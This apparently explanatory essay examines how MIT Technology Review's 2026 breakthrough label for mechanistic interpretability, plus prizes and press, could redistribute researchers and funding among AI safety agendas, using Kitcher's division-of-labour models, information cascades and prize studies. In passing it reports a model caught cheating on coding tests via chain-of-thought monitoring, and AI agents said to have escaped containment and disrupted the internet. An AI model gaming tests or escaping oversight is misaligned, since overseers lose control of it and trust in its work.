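# How breakthrough labels, prizes and popular explainers affect talent and funding in AI safety research

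## How recognition could steer safety researchers and their funders

AI safety research is work intended to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes several research agendas, which have their own problems, methods and communities but draw on the same pool of applicants, grants and jobs. On 12 January 2026, MIT Technology Review put one of them, mechanistic interpretability, on its annual list of ten breakthrough technologies. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network's behaviour from the computations inside it. Recognition here means publicly marking a topic as important, whether through a list like this, a prize or a popular explainer. Such recognition could move people and money from one safety agenda to another and leave the field with a worse mix of work. Whether it does depends partly on what the editors chose, how they chose it, and who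 could respond.

### The label of January 2026

The magazine's own journalists pick the list. In MIT Technology Review's *10 Breakthrough Technologies* (2026), they wrote that they constantly debate which technologies will define the future and once a year share "some educated guesses". The fullest account of the procedure is in MIT Technology Review's *On 10 Breakthrough Technologies* (2013), where the editors called the list "entirely subjective". They took no nominations, had no panel of judges, and drew their picks from the previous year's reporting. Until 2013 they had listed "emerging" technologies, but they changed the word because they considered it jargon that meant little to most readers.

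A funder could therefore read more into "breakthrough" than the editors meant. They introduced all ten items on the 2026 list, which also includes AI companions and embryo scoring, as advances that would bring change for better or worse. They were not praising the topics or certifying that each had passed a scientific threshold.

Will Douglas Heaven, the magazine's senior editor for AI, wrote the entry on mechanistic interpretability. He began by noting that hundreds of millions of people use chatbots that nobody fully understands, including their builders, which makes it hard to know the models' limits or set guardrails. Most of the entry concerns results from the AI company Anthropic. In 2024 its researchers identified features inside its language model Claude that corresponded to recognisable concepts, such as Michael Jordan and the Golden Gate Bridge. In 2025 they traced whole sequences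 of features from prompt to response. Heaven credited Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Neuronpedia, an open platform for exploring the features inside models.

The same issue carried a long feature by Heaven on how the method works. Anthropic's researchers train a second, more transparent network, called a sparse autoencoder, to mimic the model they want to study, then watch how the copy performs a task. Because the label and this popular explainer appeared together, a later count of applicants could not separate their effects.

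Heaven credits only a small part of the field. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has contributors at Harvard, MIT, Northeastern, King's College London and the University of Melbourne, among other places, and at small organisations such as the start-up Goodfire. A student who first read about the topic in the magazine would have seen three large companies and one platform, and might reasonably have concluded that the companies were the place to apply.

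The entry's scope is also loose. Heaven praised chain-of-thought monitoring, in which researchers read the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes out as it works. OpenAI used this to catch one of its models cheating on coding tests. The research group Arb Research classifies the technique outside interpretability in its *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, because it relies on the model's written reasoning rather than its internal states. If someone read the entry and went into monitoring, a count of interpretability applicants would miss that effect of the label. Heaven also avoided overselling the subject by ending the entry with the point that researchers disagree about how far these techniques can go.

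The label also received fairly little publicity. MIT Technology Review's press release (2026) described five of the ten technologies and did not name interpretability, covering the rest with "and more". A day later, Amy Nordrum, one of the magazine's executive editors, discussed the list on American public radio. The conversation covered AI companions, coding tools and space stations, but not interpretability (WEMU, *Will these tech trends take off in 2026?*, 2026). The label probably reached mainly the magazine's own readers and anyone to whom a recruiter or grant applicant later quoted it.

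### The agendas that could gain or lose

Interpretability researchers look inside a neural network. Evaluations researchers test from the outside what an AI system can do or tends to do, such as whether it could copy itself onto other computers or help someone make a biological weapon. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways to supervise AI systems on work that people cannot easily check. One proposed method is debate, which relies on the idea that it is easier to argue convincingly for a true claim than for a false one. Another uses a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. AI control researchers assume that the system may be working against its safeguards, and look for procedures that would still get useful work out of it while preventing sabotage. Theorists use mathematics and philosophy to study topics such as agency, goals and guarantees of safe behaviour. Governance researchers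 work on laws, standards and institutions.

These agendas differed greatly in size before the label. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, which Arb Research compiled partly to help orient new researchers, organises some 800 links to recent technical work. Adding up its entries gives roughly 200 outputs under interpretability and 180 under evaluations, against 22 under control and 10 under debate and weak-to-strong supervision together. The review excludes governance and other policy work. The numbers are only a rough guide to size, since they count links rather than people or dollars, and the compilers spent only about two hours on each entry. The compilers also acknowledge that they mostly capture problems on which researchers can already write a paper, which probably understates theory. Even so, interpretability was clearly an established topic before the magazine recognised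 it.

### Recognising a topic, a field or a person

Some recognition can draw attention to AI safety without favouring a particular research agenda. In October 2024 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded the Nobel Prize in Physics to Geoffrey Hinton and John Hopfield for discoveries that made machine learning with neural networks possible. Hinton was already one of the best-known scientists warning about the dangers of AI, and the prize gave his warnings a larger audience. But the Academy was not honouring safety research. If the prize drew people into safety work, it would have enlarged the field as a whole, with no obvious tilt towards interpretability or any other agenda.

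A breakthrough label names a topic that a newcomer can choose to work on, whereas a student may admire someone on a list of people without learning which problem to work on. TIME magazine's annual TIME100 AI list names individuals, including company heads, researchers and artists. MIT Technology Review also publishes a list of people, Innovators Under 35. Its 2026 winners included three researchers from the MIT Media Lab, for work on AI accountability, population-scale simulation and self-assembling space architecture.

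A label can add entrants to a research agenda by bringing new people into safety research or by diverting people from other agendas. Suppose that 100 people enter safety research each year and 30 of them choose interpretability. If a label brings 20 more people into the field, all to work on interpretability, that agenda's share rises from 30% to 42% and the other agendas still have 70 entrants. If the label instead diverts 20 people from other agendas, interpretability's share rises to 50% and the others fall from 70 entrants to 50. Interpretability has 50 entrants in both cases, so that number alone doesn't show whether other agendas lost people.

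Where the newcomers come from therefore matters. The undated essay *A Technical Primer on Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that interest from experts outside the field would be broadly useful for AI safety. One of its examples is biology, where researchers have begun to use interpretability methods on models trained on biological data. A biologist who takes up interpretability would not otherwise have designed control protocols, so the other safety agendas lose nothing. But when a computer science student choosing between interpretability and control picks interpretability, control research loses a potential researcher.

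### From a label to a career or a grant

Students have to choose a topic early and with little information. A label can make them aware of a topic and lead them to expect that reviewers will value papers on it and employers will hire for it. This can happen even if they doubt that the magazine's editors are good judges of safety research, as long as they believe others will be impressed. A student might then read an explainer, take a course, try a small project and apply to a fellowship some months after the label appeared. The effect would show up in applications broken down by research agenda.

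Funders who cannot judge whether a technical proposal is promising will also look for outside signs, and a press label is easy to look up. Applicants can quote the label in proposals, and programme officers can show it to their boards. Its influence is probably weakest among specialist funders, who know the field better than journalists do, and strongest among new donors and investors.

Funders also hear from other advisers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), published in July 2026, presents the views of more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, with the stated hope of informing research funding. Its summary lists three priorities as critical: preventing and withstanding misuse, the safety of models that anyone can download, and evaluations and control methods that still work on systems that resist oversight. Interpretability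 is not one of these headings. Within six months of the label, funders who took expert advice therefore had a reason to support other work. If interpretability grants stayed flat, the label could still have raised funding while the expert advice lowered it.

Employers respond to what they expect from candidates, customers and investors. A company might enlarge its interpretability team because good applicants have become easy to find, or because the work reassures clients. Students then notice the new jobs and may train for them. This loop is the most likely way for the small push from January's list to have lasting effects.

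A surge of interest in a topic may not lead to more research if mentors have no room for newcomers. In the MATS fellowship, which places aspiring safety researchers with experienced mentors, applicants apply to a stream, meaning one mentor or a group of mentors with a shared agenda. If a stream has five places and its applications rise from 50 to 100, it still takes five fellows, and the acceptance rate falls from 10% to 5%. The mentor may get stronger fellows, and some of the 95 rejected applicants may turn to another agenda, so a breakthrough label on one topic could also bring researchers to others.

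Grant review can absorb a surge in the same way, but only if reviewers set aside a fixed sum for each agenda. Many panels rank all proposals together. Suppose such a panel has 20 grants to give and 100 proposals of similar quality, 40 of them on interpretability. It will fund about 8 of those 40. If interpretability proposals double to 80 and the other 60 stay the same, it will fund about 11, and the other agendas will lose three grants even though no reviewer has changed their mind about what matters. Gatekeepers may also deliberately accommodate the demand. A fellowship can add streams where demand is high, and mentors and reviewers read the same press as everybody else. A jump in applications is therefore weak evidence that the division of people and money has changed, which has to be checked against places filled and grants paid.

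### Growth that came before the label

*MIT Technology Review* editors' descriptions of their method suggest that growth often comes before the label, not after it as the argument so far assumes. David Rotman, an editor at the magazine, explained in Digital Trends' *MIT Technology Review predicts the 10 breakthrough technologies of 2020* that the process starts by asking writers and editors for the most important advances they had been writing and thinking about over the last year. Pontin (2015), in *On 10 Breakthrough Technologies*, described the picks as the greatest breakthroughs "of previous months". Nordrum, in GBH's *From advanced robots to green steel* (2025), said that the newsroom looks for a "tipping point", a reason to think that wide adoption or commercial growth becomes likely this year.

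Interpretability fits that description well. Its public record before the label includes these dates:

- 2024: Anthropic announces that its researchers have found recognisable concepts inside Claude, including the Golden Gate Bridge.
- 27 March 2025: Fortune (2025) covers Anthropic's newer work, introduces its readers to the term "mechanistic interpretability", and reports the view of Anthropic's Josh Batson that the field is making rapid progress.
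- September 2025: Sharkey and colleagues publish their survey of the field's open problems in a machine learning journal.
- Early December 2025: MIT Technology Review lays out the pages of its January issue, with the entry in place.

By the time the list appeared, a business magazine had been explaining the topic to general readers for nine months. Students and funders could also see the research results that caught the editors' attention. A common cause like this can produce both the label and the growth, even if the label has no effect on the growth.

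A hypothetical agenda that had 100 applicants last year and is growing by 50% a year will have 150 this year without a label. If it gets a label and 160 people apply, a before-and-after comparison will attribute 60 applicants to the label, when it added only 10. Comparing the result with the old trend only partly fixes this, because the editors look for topics that are about to grow faster. If they choose well, growth would have risen above trend even without the label, and the estimate of its effect will be too high. If they tend to pick topics at the height of their popularity, growth will slow afterwards and a useful label will appear to have had no effect.

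Later events make it harder to isolate the January label's effect on the number of applicants by the end of 2026. In October the same magazine reported on a 26,000-word blog post by Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire. As Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarised the story, Cammarata argued that neural networks may be much easier to understand than researchers had supposed. For instance, a neuron in an old image-recognition model that responded to both cars and cats turned out to be detecting a V shape common to both. Some readers called the post the most important AI paper of the year. Chris Potts of Stanford thought it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understood less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. The post appeared during a summer of revelations that groups of AI agents built by leading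 companies had escaped containment and disrupted the public internet, which gave people a reason to take up almost any kind of safety work. The large laboratories were also revising their own interpretability plans during 2026.

A better test is a matched comparison of recognised topics with unrecognised ones that had been growing in the same way. Good matches are scarce because there is only one label and a handful of safety agendas. Evaluations had a similar volume of output in 2025, but governments and companies had their own reasons to pay for tests of dangerous capabilities, and those reasons changed after January.

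## What economic models predict when credit is unequal

A surge of people into interpretability harms AI safety only if those people would have achieved more elsewhere, so even a perfect count of applicants would not show whether the label did any harm. Economists and philosophers of science have built simple models of how researchers choose topics. In these models, extra recognition sometimes improves the mix of work and sometimes makes it worse.

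### When a portfolio is distorted

A field's portfolio is the way it divides people and money among research agendas. The marginal value of an agenda is the extra progress expected from adding one researcher to it. A portfolio has a distortion if moving one researcher between agendas would raise the field's expected progress. For example, if control has a higher marginal value than interpretability, moving a researcher from interpretability to control would raise expected progress. In symbols, let V(n₁, n₂, …) be the expected progress with nᵢ people on each agenda i. There is a distortion if, for some pair of agendas i and j, V increases when nᵢ rises by one and nⱼ falls by one. The same definition applies to moving dollars.

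In a good portfolio, marginal values are therefore about equal across all agendas that have any researchers, though not exactly equal, because researchers come in whole numbers. Headcounts can still differ. Interpretability had far more output than control in 2025, which could reflect a good portfolio or a bad one, depending on how much the next researcher would add to each.

Suppose twelve researchers choose between two agendas. Agenda A has a 60% chance of being workable at all, and agenda B a 40% chance. On a workable agenda, each researcher independently has a 10% chance of finding the solution. With a people on A and b on B, the expected number of solved agendas is

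0.6(1 − 0.9^a) + 0.4(1 − 0.9^b)

where 0.9^a is the chance that everyone on a workable A fails. The best split is 8 on A and 4 on B, which gives 0.479. At that point the last person on either agenda adds about 0.029 and would add only about 0.026 on the other.

### Why individual choices miss the best split

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They all agree that X-ray photographs offer a better chance than guesswork with toy models, so they all choose the X-rays. But only the models could have revealed the structure, so the chemists never find it. Each made a sensible choice, but the community would have done better if a few had tried the less promising method. In the worked example, all twelve researchers choose A for the same reason, which cuts the expected number of solutions to 0.431.

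Kitcher also derived the best split for cases in which each extra researcher adds less than the last:

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

Here n is the number of researchers who should use the better method, N is the total number of researchers, p₁ and p₂ are the chances of success that the two methods would approach with unlimited staff, and k measures how quickly a method's chance of success rises as people are added. With the figures above, k is about 0.105 and n is 7.9, close to the 8 found by direct calculation.

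In Kitcher's story, the chemists in a neighbouring country are vainer and do better. They all want a prize, and everyone on the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. This makes a crowded method less attractive, so some chemists move to the neglected one. If all twelve researchers in the example are on A and share its credit equally, each can expect 0.036 units of credit, while a lone researcher on B could expect 0.040, so someone moves to B. Researchers keep moving until 10 are on A and 2 are on B, which gives 0.467 expected solutions.

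That is much better than 12 and 0, but it still leaves two people too many on A. Researchers compare the average credit per person, while the field gains only what each extra person adds. The tenth researcher on A collects 0.039 in expected credit but adds only 0.023 to expected solutions. The difference comes out of the other nine researchers' expected credit. On B, the same person would add 0.032 to expected solutions. Kitcher found that prize-seekers can come close to the ideal, but only if a method's chance of success rises quickly as people join. With a 10% chance of success per person, it rises too slowly.

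Science usually rewards researchers by the priority rule, which gives nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, argued that this rule allocates researchers efficiently where a second success brings society little extra benefit, because it discourages them from joining a project that many others are already pursuing. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, objected that this argument assumes the first finding will hold up, and that the rule discourages the replications that would check it. Rewarding striking interpretability results has the same weakness if careful follow-up work earns little credit.

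Kleinberg and Oren (2011), in *Mechanisms for (mis)allocating scientific credit*, studied a more general version with many projects of differing importance and found that sharing credit equally can again lead to a poor division of labour. Carmon, Fosli and Gruver (2018), in *Incentives in Choosing Academic Research Projects*, report that with n identical researchers, the best division can be worth up to 2 − 1/n times as much as a stable one, or 1.92 times as much for twelve researchers.

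In a simple case that reaches that limit, one project is worth 12, eleven others are worth 1 each, and any project is certain to succeed if someone works on it. If all twelve researchers choose the big project, each gets 1 unit of credit and nobody gains by switching. Together they produce 12 units of value, but they would have produced 23 if each had taken a different project.

Kleinberg and Oren's remedy was to give some projects more credit than their importance alone would justify. As *The Authorship Dilemma* (2012) summarises the result, research communities may have to over-reward their key challenges to make sure someone solves them. On this account, unequal credit can be useful if it goes to the right projects.

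### What a premium does to the split

A breakthrough label works like extra credit if it leads reviewers, employers or donors to value work on the labelled agenda more than equally good work elsewhere. The table below adds this premium to the worked example and shows the split of researchers at which none would gain by switching agendas.

| Credit rule | On A | On B | Expected solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
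| Best possible split | 8 | 4 | 0.479 |
| Equal sharing, no premium | 10 | 2 | 0.467 |
| 25% premium on A | 12 | 0 | 0.431 |
| 25% premium on B | 8 | 4 | 0.479 |
| 50% premium on B | 6 | 6 | 0.469 |
| 100% premium on B | 3 | 9 | 0.408 |

A 25% premium on A moves everyone from B to A, which leaves the field as badly off as Kitcher's first group of chemists, and a 12% premium would have been enough to do this. Crowding lowers expected credit per head on A, before any premium, by 16% as its staff grows from 8 to 12, but a 25% premium outweighs that. The same premium on B instead corrects the original imbalance completely, but doubling the credit for B draws so many people to it that the field does worse than with nobody on B. Recognising a neglected agenda can therefore help the field, as long as the extra credit isn't too large. Whether interpretability resembled A or B in January 2026 is a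 matter of judgement, and experts disagree.

The losses can also be small. In the table, equal sharing without any premium reduces the field's expected solutions by 2.6%, and the premium on A reduces them by 10%. The size of the premium that recognition carries in practice has to be measured, and researchers have studied it through prizes in other sciences.

All these figures assume that researchers split a fixed amount of credit, which Carmon and colleagues doubt. When two groups publish close results at about the same time, each usually gets more than half the credit it would have received alone, and the same probably holds for awards and media exposure. If every successful researcher gets full credit however many others succeed, crowding no longer deters anyone. All twelve researchers then choose A even without a premium, because a 6% chance of full credit there is better than a 4% chance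 on B. A label isn't split either, since any number of people can cite it in their applications without using it up.

Fear of losing a race discourages researchers from crowding into the same projects. Carmon and colleagues added a penalty for researchers when someone else solves their chosen project. For identical researchers, a suitable penalty reduced the worst-case loss factor from 2 to below 1.5, and in simulations with 50 researchers and 100 projects it improved the outcome by more than 10%. A student who expects a large company to publish first may therefore avoid a fashionable topic.

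Researchers must also know how many others have chosen each agenda. Kitcher admitted that his scientists have unrealistically good information. The philosophers Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon took this criticism further, and Weisberg reports on the project page *Division of Cognitive Labor* that small changes to two assumptions undermine Kitcher's and Strevens's conclusions. Suppose a new group of twelve sees last year's split of 8 on A and 4 on B, and each chooses without knowing what the others are doing. Joining A as a ninth researcher looks better than joining B as a fifth (0.041 against 0.033), so all twelve pick A. Students who read the same list in the same month are in a similar position.

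Strevens's later paper, *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), examines how the credit system can fail. He uses "herding" to mean that one research programme ends up with far more people than it should have. He notes that crowding can slow this rush but not fully reverse it, so if researchers start out biased towards one programme, too many will still join.

### How people copy each other

The discussion so far has assumed that each researcher knows how promising the agendas are. Newcomers to AI safety mostly don't, but they can look at what other people chose. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes how this can lead to an informational cascade, in which people do best to copy those before them whatever their own information suggests.

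Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, explain the idea with three people called Ann, Bob and Carol. Suppose they are students choosing between interpretability and control, which look equally good at first. Each has a private hunch that is right 60% of the time, and sees the earlier choices but not the hunches behind them.

1. Ann follows her hunch and picks interpretability.
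2. Bob can work out what Ann's hunch was. If his own agrees, he picks interpretability too. If it points to control, the two hunches cancel out and he tosses a coin.
3. Suppose Bob has picked interpretability. Carol knows that Ann's hunch favoured it and that Bob's probably did. Even if her own hunch favours control, the evidence from the other two outweighs it, so she picks interpretability.
4. Dan learns nothing from Carol's choice, since she would have made it either way. He is in the same position as she was and also picks interpretability, as does everyone after him.

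The chance that a cascade has begun by the time the third student chooses is 76%. By the formula in the 1992 paper, the crowd ends up on the wrong agenda 37% of the time, so following it is right 63% of the time, hardly better than the 60% a student could manage alone. If 25 such students pooled their hunches and went with the majority, they would be right about 85% of the time, but once students start copying, their choices stop adding information.

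Ann sees a published list before she chooses. If she believes the editors' judgement is even slightly more reliable than her own hunch, she follows the list, and so does everyone after her. No student's own information then affects any choice, so the students' choices are exactly as reliable as the editors' judgement. But a student who uses MIT Technology Review's list to choose between interpretability and control is relying on a comparison its editors did not make.

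Funders can fall into the same pattern. Bikhchandani and colleagues gave the example of a journal referee who learns that another journal has rejected a manuscript, and who should therefore lean towards rejecting it too. A donor who hears that two foundations have turned down a proposal might reason the same way. The 2021 review cites evidence that this happens even when the stakes are very high, with patients refusing good kidneys for transplant because others ahead of them in the queue had done so.

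Cascades are also easy to break. No matter how many students follow Ann and Bob, the later choices add no evidence to the first two. One public result in favour of control, even if it were no more reliable than a single student's hunch, would be enough for students who privately favour control to act on that view again.

The prediction is weaker for AI safety than for kidney patients, because safety researchers publish their reasons as well as their choices. When people in the model can see each other's information, they eventually settle on the right answer. Latecomers may also avoid a popular agenda because it has fewer places left. Cascades are therefore most likely to affect people who see that a topic is popular but haven't read the debate behind it, such as students and donors new to the field.

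A community that shares all its results can still settle on one approach too early if it only gets results from the approaches it tries. The philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated groups of scientists choosing between two methods, one slightly better than the other. Each scientist used whichever method looked better, based on their own results and those of their contacts. When early results happened to favour the worse method and everyone saw them, everyone adopted that method and nobody gathered the evidence that would have exposed the mistake. Groups in which each scientist heard from only a few others found the better method more often, because some of them kept using it long enough to show that it was better.

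In 1954 the gastroenterologist Palmer examined stomach biopsies from more than 1,000 patients, saw no bacteria living there, and convinced most researchers to drop the hypothesis that bacteria cause ulcers. But he had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. Robin Warren saw the bacterium in a human stomach in 1979, and he and Barry Marshall later shared a Nobel Prize for showing that it is the main cause of ulcers. Researchers lost decades because so few of them had kept pursuing the unpopular hypothesis.

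Zollman concluded that a community needs temporary diversity, with enough people working on rival approaches until the evidence is in, followed by agreement. When the simulated scientists were both poorly connected and very stubborn, they failed to agree. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2015) found in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* that the advantage of limiting communication disappears under other settings of the model, so Zollman's result is a poor argument for discouraging press coverage. It is safer to conclude that keeping several approaches going for a while is valuable. The 12 and 0 split therefore has a drawback that the table omits, because if nobody works on B, nobody finds out whether it was workable.

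### When concentration is right

A small field should sometimes put everyone on one agenda. In the worked example, the first four researchers should all work on agenda A, and the fifth is the first who would add more by working on B. The case for spreading researchers across agendas gets stronger as the field grows.

The example also assumes that each extra researcher adds less than the one before. This may not hold for an agenda that depends on shared tools. A platform like Neuronpedia takes effort to build, but it then makes everyone's experiments easier to run, so the tenth researcher may achieve more than the second did. Kitcher modelled this with an S-shaped curve, on which progress is slow at first, speeds up once enough people have joined, and levels off when the method has all the researchers it can use.

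Suppose each agenda needs twelve people to reach its full potential. On Kitcher's curve, the chance of success with n people is p(3x² − 2x³), where p is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and x is n/12. Putting all twelve on A now gives 0.600 expected solutions, while the 8 and 4 split gives 0.548. The premium on A that made the outcome worse in the earlier table would now produce the best possible outcome.

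Increasing returns also make mistakes harder to undo. If a label draws all twelve researchers to B instead, the expected number of solutions falls to 0.400. Each researcher on B can then expect 0.033 in credit, but one who left for A alone could expect only 0.012, so nobody leaves. Switching would be worthwhile for each person only if at least four moved together. Kitcher saw this as an argument for powerful laboratory directors, who can move a whole group at once. Research managers at AI companies and funders who pay for new teams also have that power, but a student choosing alone does not.

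Spillovers between agendas are another reason to concentrate researchers on one agenda. For example, evaluators might use interpretability tools to check whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose that solving A also delivers half the benefit of solving B, and that researchers get no credit for this side benefit. The best split is then 10 researchers on A and 2 on B, the same split that equal credit-sharing produces. A label that pushed the last two researchers onto A would still do harm, though less than it would without the spillover.

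Kitcher left out differences in talent, which make it matter who moves as well as how many. Suppose all twelve researchers have the usual 10% chance on A, but only two have it on B and the other ten have a 2% chance there. The best split is again ten on A and two on B, with the two specialists on B. If a label draws both specialists to A, expected solutions drop from 0.467 to 0.431.

These arguments justify concentration only if they apply to the agenda that gets the label. Editors who pick a topic for its recent results may well pick one with good tools and a critical mass of people, which would make their label more useful than the basic model suggests. But they may equally pick one that already has all the people it can use.

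### What it costs to change topic

In the models, researchers move freely between topics until nobody can gain by moving, but real scientists have skills, equipment and reputations tied to their topics. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, measured how much these ties matter in American biomedical research. The National Institutes of Health sometimes invites applications on a specified topic, and Myers looked at which scientists responded, how close the topic was to their earlier work and how much money was on offer.

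Scientists applied mainly when a funding call nearly matched what they were already doing, though money also made some difference. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity to the requested topic had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

According to the abstract of an earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), shifting a scientist's direction by one standard deviation took four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year. Myers called a shift of that size "a qualitatively small difference". The published abstract omits these figures but keeps the conclusion that switching costs are large.

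A magazine's label offers no money, so if AI safety researchers resemble those biomedical scientists, hardly any established researcher in control or evaluations would move to interpretability because of it. AI safety researchers may switch topics more easily, since many use the same models and programming tools and have no laboratory to re-equip. Even so, a label is most likely to affect people who have not yet chosen a topic and have nothing to give up.

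Early choices also last because it is hard to switch research areas. In a hypothetical field of 1,000 researchers with 100 new entrants a year, a label that diverts 20 of one year's entrants moves only 2% of the field, but those 20 may stay where they are for most of their careers. If the label diverts 20 entrants a year for five years, it moves 10%. A funder who later wants to restore the balance would spend less by steering new entrants than by moving people already trained.

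Paying established scientists to change direction may still be worthwhile, because Myers found that the scientists who pursued targeted grants tended to be more productive, which may more than offset the extra cost of attracting them. A funder who thinks a label has drawn too many people to one agenda could therefore try a well-funded call for work on another, and should expect most applicants to come from closely related topics.

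## What prizes and press coverage did in other sciences

Scientific prizes can be used to test whether attention alone draws researchers to a topic, because any prize money usually goes to the winner. Myers found that biomedical scientists rarely moved far from their old topics even for money, which might suggest that a label offering no money is unlikely to move anyone. Committees have awarded thousands of prizes, so researchers can make the matched comparisons that are so hard to make in AI safety.

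A prize could plausibly draw scientists to a topic or drive them away. *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* (Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2021) takes both possibilities from the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman. Scientists may conclude from a prize that the topic offers good career prospects, or that its best work is done and the honours have gone. Winners tend to move to new topics afterwards.

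### Prizewinning topics and their matches

Jin and colleagues collected 405 prizes awarded 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007, and linked them to 11,539 topics in 19 disciplines. The prizes ranged from the Wolf Prize to hundreds of lesser-known ones listed on Wikipedia. The publication data came from Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of more than 172 million publications. Its builders took its topics from Wikipedia's articles on scientific subjects and used software to sort papers into them.

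For each prizewinning topic, the researchers looked for five topics in the same discipline that had won no prize but had grown in the same way over the ten years before the prize. They compared each topic's papers, its citations, the citations of its leading scientists, and its numbers of continuing scientists, new entrants and "stars" (people among the most-cited 5% of their discipline). Prizewinning topics and their matches did not differ significantly on any of these measures in any year up to the prize. The researchers left out the roughly 4% of prizewinning topics that had no suitable matches.

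The study uses difference-in-differences, which compares how much two groups changed. The matched topics show how much growth to expect without a prize. By the study's estimates, a typical matched topic attracted 2.12 times as many new entrants a year in the decade after the prize as in the decade before, and a typical prizewinning topic attracted 2.60 times as many. Most of the prizewinning topic's growth would therefore have happened anyway, so a before-and-after comparison of prizewinning topics alone would overstate the prize's effect. The increase associated with the prize is about 23% (2.60 / 2.12 ≈ 1.23).

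The gap opened in the year after the prize and kept widening. The table shows its average size over the following decade, calculated from the regression estimates, and its size at the end of that decade.

| Measure | Average gap over ten years | Gap in the tenth year |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 24% | 40% |
| Citations | 18% | 33% |
| Citations of the topic's leading scientists | 21% | 25% |
| Continuing scientists | 31% | 55% |
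| New entrants | 23% | 37% |
| Star scientists | 29% | 47% |

The figures for stars are surprising after Myers's results, since stars have the most to lose by changing direction. This is probably partly because the topics are narrow, with more than 11,000 across 19 disciplines, and a single paper counts as entry. A chemist can publish on a neighbouring topic without re-equipping a laboratory. Jin and colleagues read the figure for continuing scientists as a sign that prizewinning topics retain people, but some of the 55% must come from the extra entrants, because someone who enters a topic one year and stays counts as a continuing scientist the next.

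Of the new entrants to prizewinning topics, 46% were publishing their first paper, and the rest had previously published on other topics. The fastest-growing topics, which ended up about four and a half times as large as their matched topics, also drew newcomers whose earlier topics were 11.6% more diverse than those of newcomers to the matched topics.

These are averages, and many topics do not follow them. Only 60% of prizewinning topics outgrew their matched topics, compared with about 50% expected by chance. A prize is therefore a weak predictor of any one topic's growth. Interpretability could fail to outgrow the other safety agendas after January 2026 even if labels speed up growth on average.

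### Which prizes went with more growth

Growth was greater when the winner had started work on the topic recently, and when the prize was limited to one discipline or came with money. Recency mattered most. When the winner's work was one standard deviation more recent, the tenth-year gap was 13.8% larger for new entrants and 14.6% larger for citations. The citation gap was 5.3% larger for a discipline-specific prize and 1.9% larger for a prize with money. Jin and colleagues allowed for how well known each prize was, using its age, number of past awards and Wikipedia traffic, so these differences do not simply reflect fame.

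Grants did not explain the growth. The team had funding records for 2,853 prizewinning topics that received grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1985 and 2005. These topics had no more NIH funding than their matches before the prize, and their funding stayed flat afterwards, but they still outgrew the matches. The result was the same when the team compared them only with matches that also had NIH grants.

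People can therefore move towards a recognised topic without public money following them. In AI safety, too, applications and grants may respond differently to the same label. But the evidence comes from one agency, whose expert reviewers had their own views about which biomedical topics deserved support. A new donor without them might behave quite differently.

### How far the matched comparison can be trusted

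Jin and colleagues call the relation between prizes and growth "non-causal". They matched topics on past growth, which rules out that prizewinning topics had simply been growing faster all along, but the committee members, who are experts, may have recognised which topics were about to take off. MIT Technology Review's list has the same problem, because the magazine looks for a "tipping point".

Two things make a real effect more plausible. First, the topics had grown in parallel for ten years, and the gap opened just after the prize. That would be an odd coincidence unless committees regularly timed their awards to turning points. Second, winning involves a good deal of luck. In 1994 the International Congress of Mathematicians acknowledged that past Fields Medal winners were only a selection from a much larger group whose impact was at least as great. If committees choose somewhat arbitrarily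 among equals, the topics they pass over make a fair comparison.

How Jin and colleagues assigned topics to prizes is a bigger weakness for readers interested in magazine lists. Committees usually honour people, so the team had to decide which topics to count as prizewinning. They counted every topic on which the winner had published at least ten papers, after checking that this threshold matched what scientists are known for according to Wikipedia. That gives roughly four topics per award, and the committee may have had only one of them in mind. If so, the average across topics understates the change in the honoured one.

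Every prizewinning topic has a productive, newly famous scientist working on it, who may find it easier to recruit students and collaborators after the prize. Some of the topic's growth could come from that scientist's laboratory and contacts. When editors put a topic on a list, no individual scientist wins, so this source of growth is weaker or missing.

The comparison can also overstate a prize's effect if recognised topics draw people away from their matches. Suppose that two topics each attract 100 entrants a year and a prize diverts 10 people from one to the other. The winner now has 110 and its match has 90, a gap of 22%, although the winner gained only 10% and the discipline as a whole gained nobody. Jin and colleagues chose matches from the same discipline, which is where diverted people would most likely come from. With thousands of topics, the losses to any one of them are probably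 small, and the team found no unusual growth among the matches after the prize year. Still, their figures measure how much faster recognised topics grew than others, and don't separate growth that was new to science from growth that came from other topics losing people.

### What happens to work close to the winner's

A topic can grow while some of the people already working on it lose out. In *Status Spillovers*, Reschke, Azoulay and Stuart asked whether a prize makes other scientists pay more or less attention to research similar to the winner's. They studied 393 scientists appointed as investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute between 1984 and 2003. The institute is a large American funder of biomedical research, and the appointment is one of the highest honours for a mid-career scientist.

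The team took the papers each winner had published in the two years before appointment and used a National Library of Medicine algorithm to find 23,336 earlier papers on closely related subjects. The team matched each of these "neighbours" with a random paper on an unrelated subject from the same issue of the same journal. All the papers were published before the appointment, so the prize could not have affected their quality.

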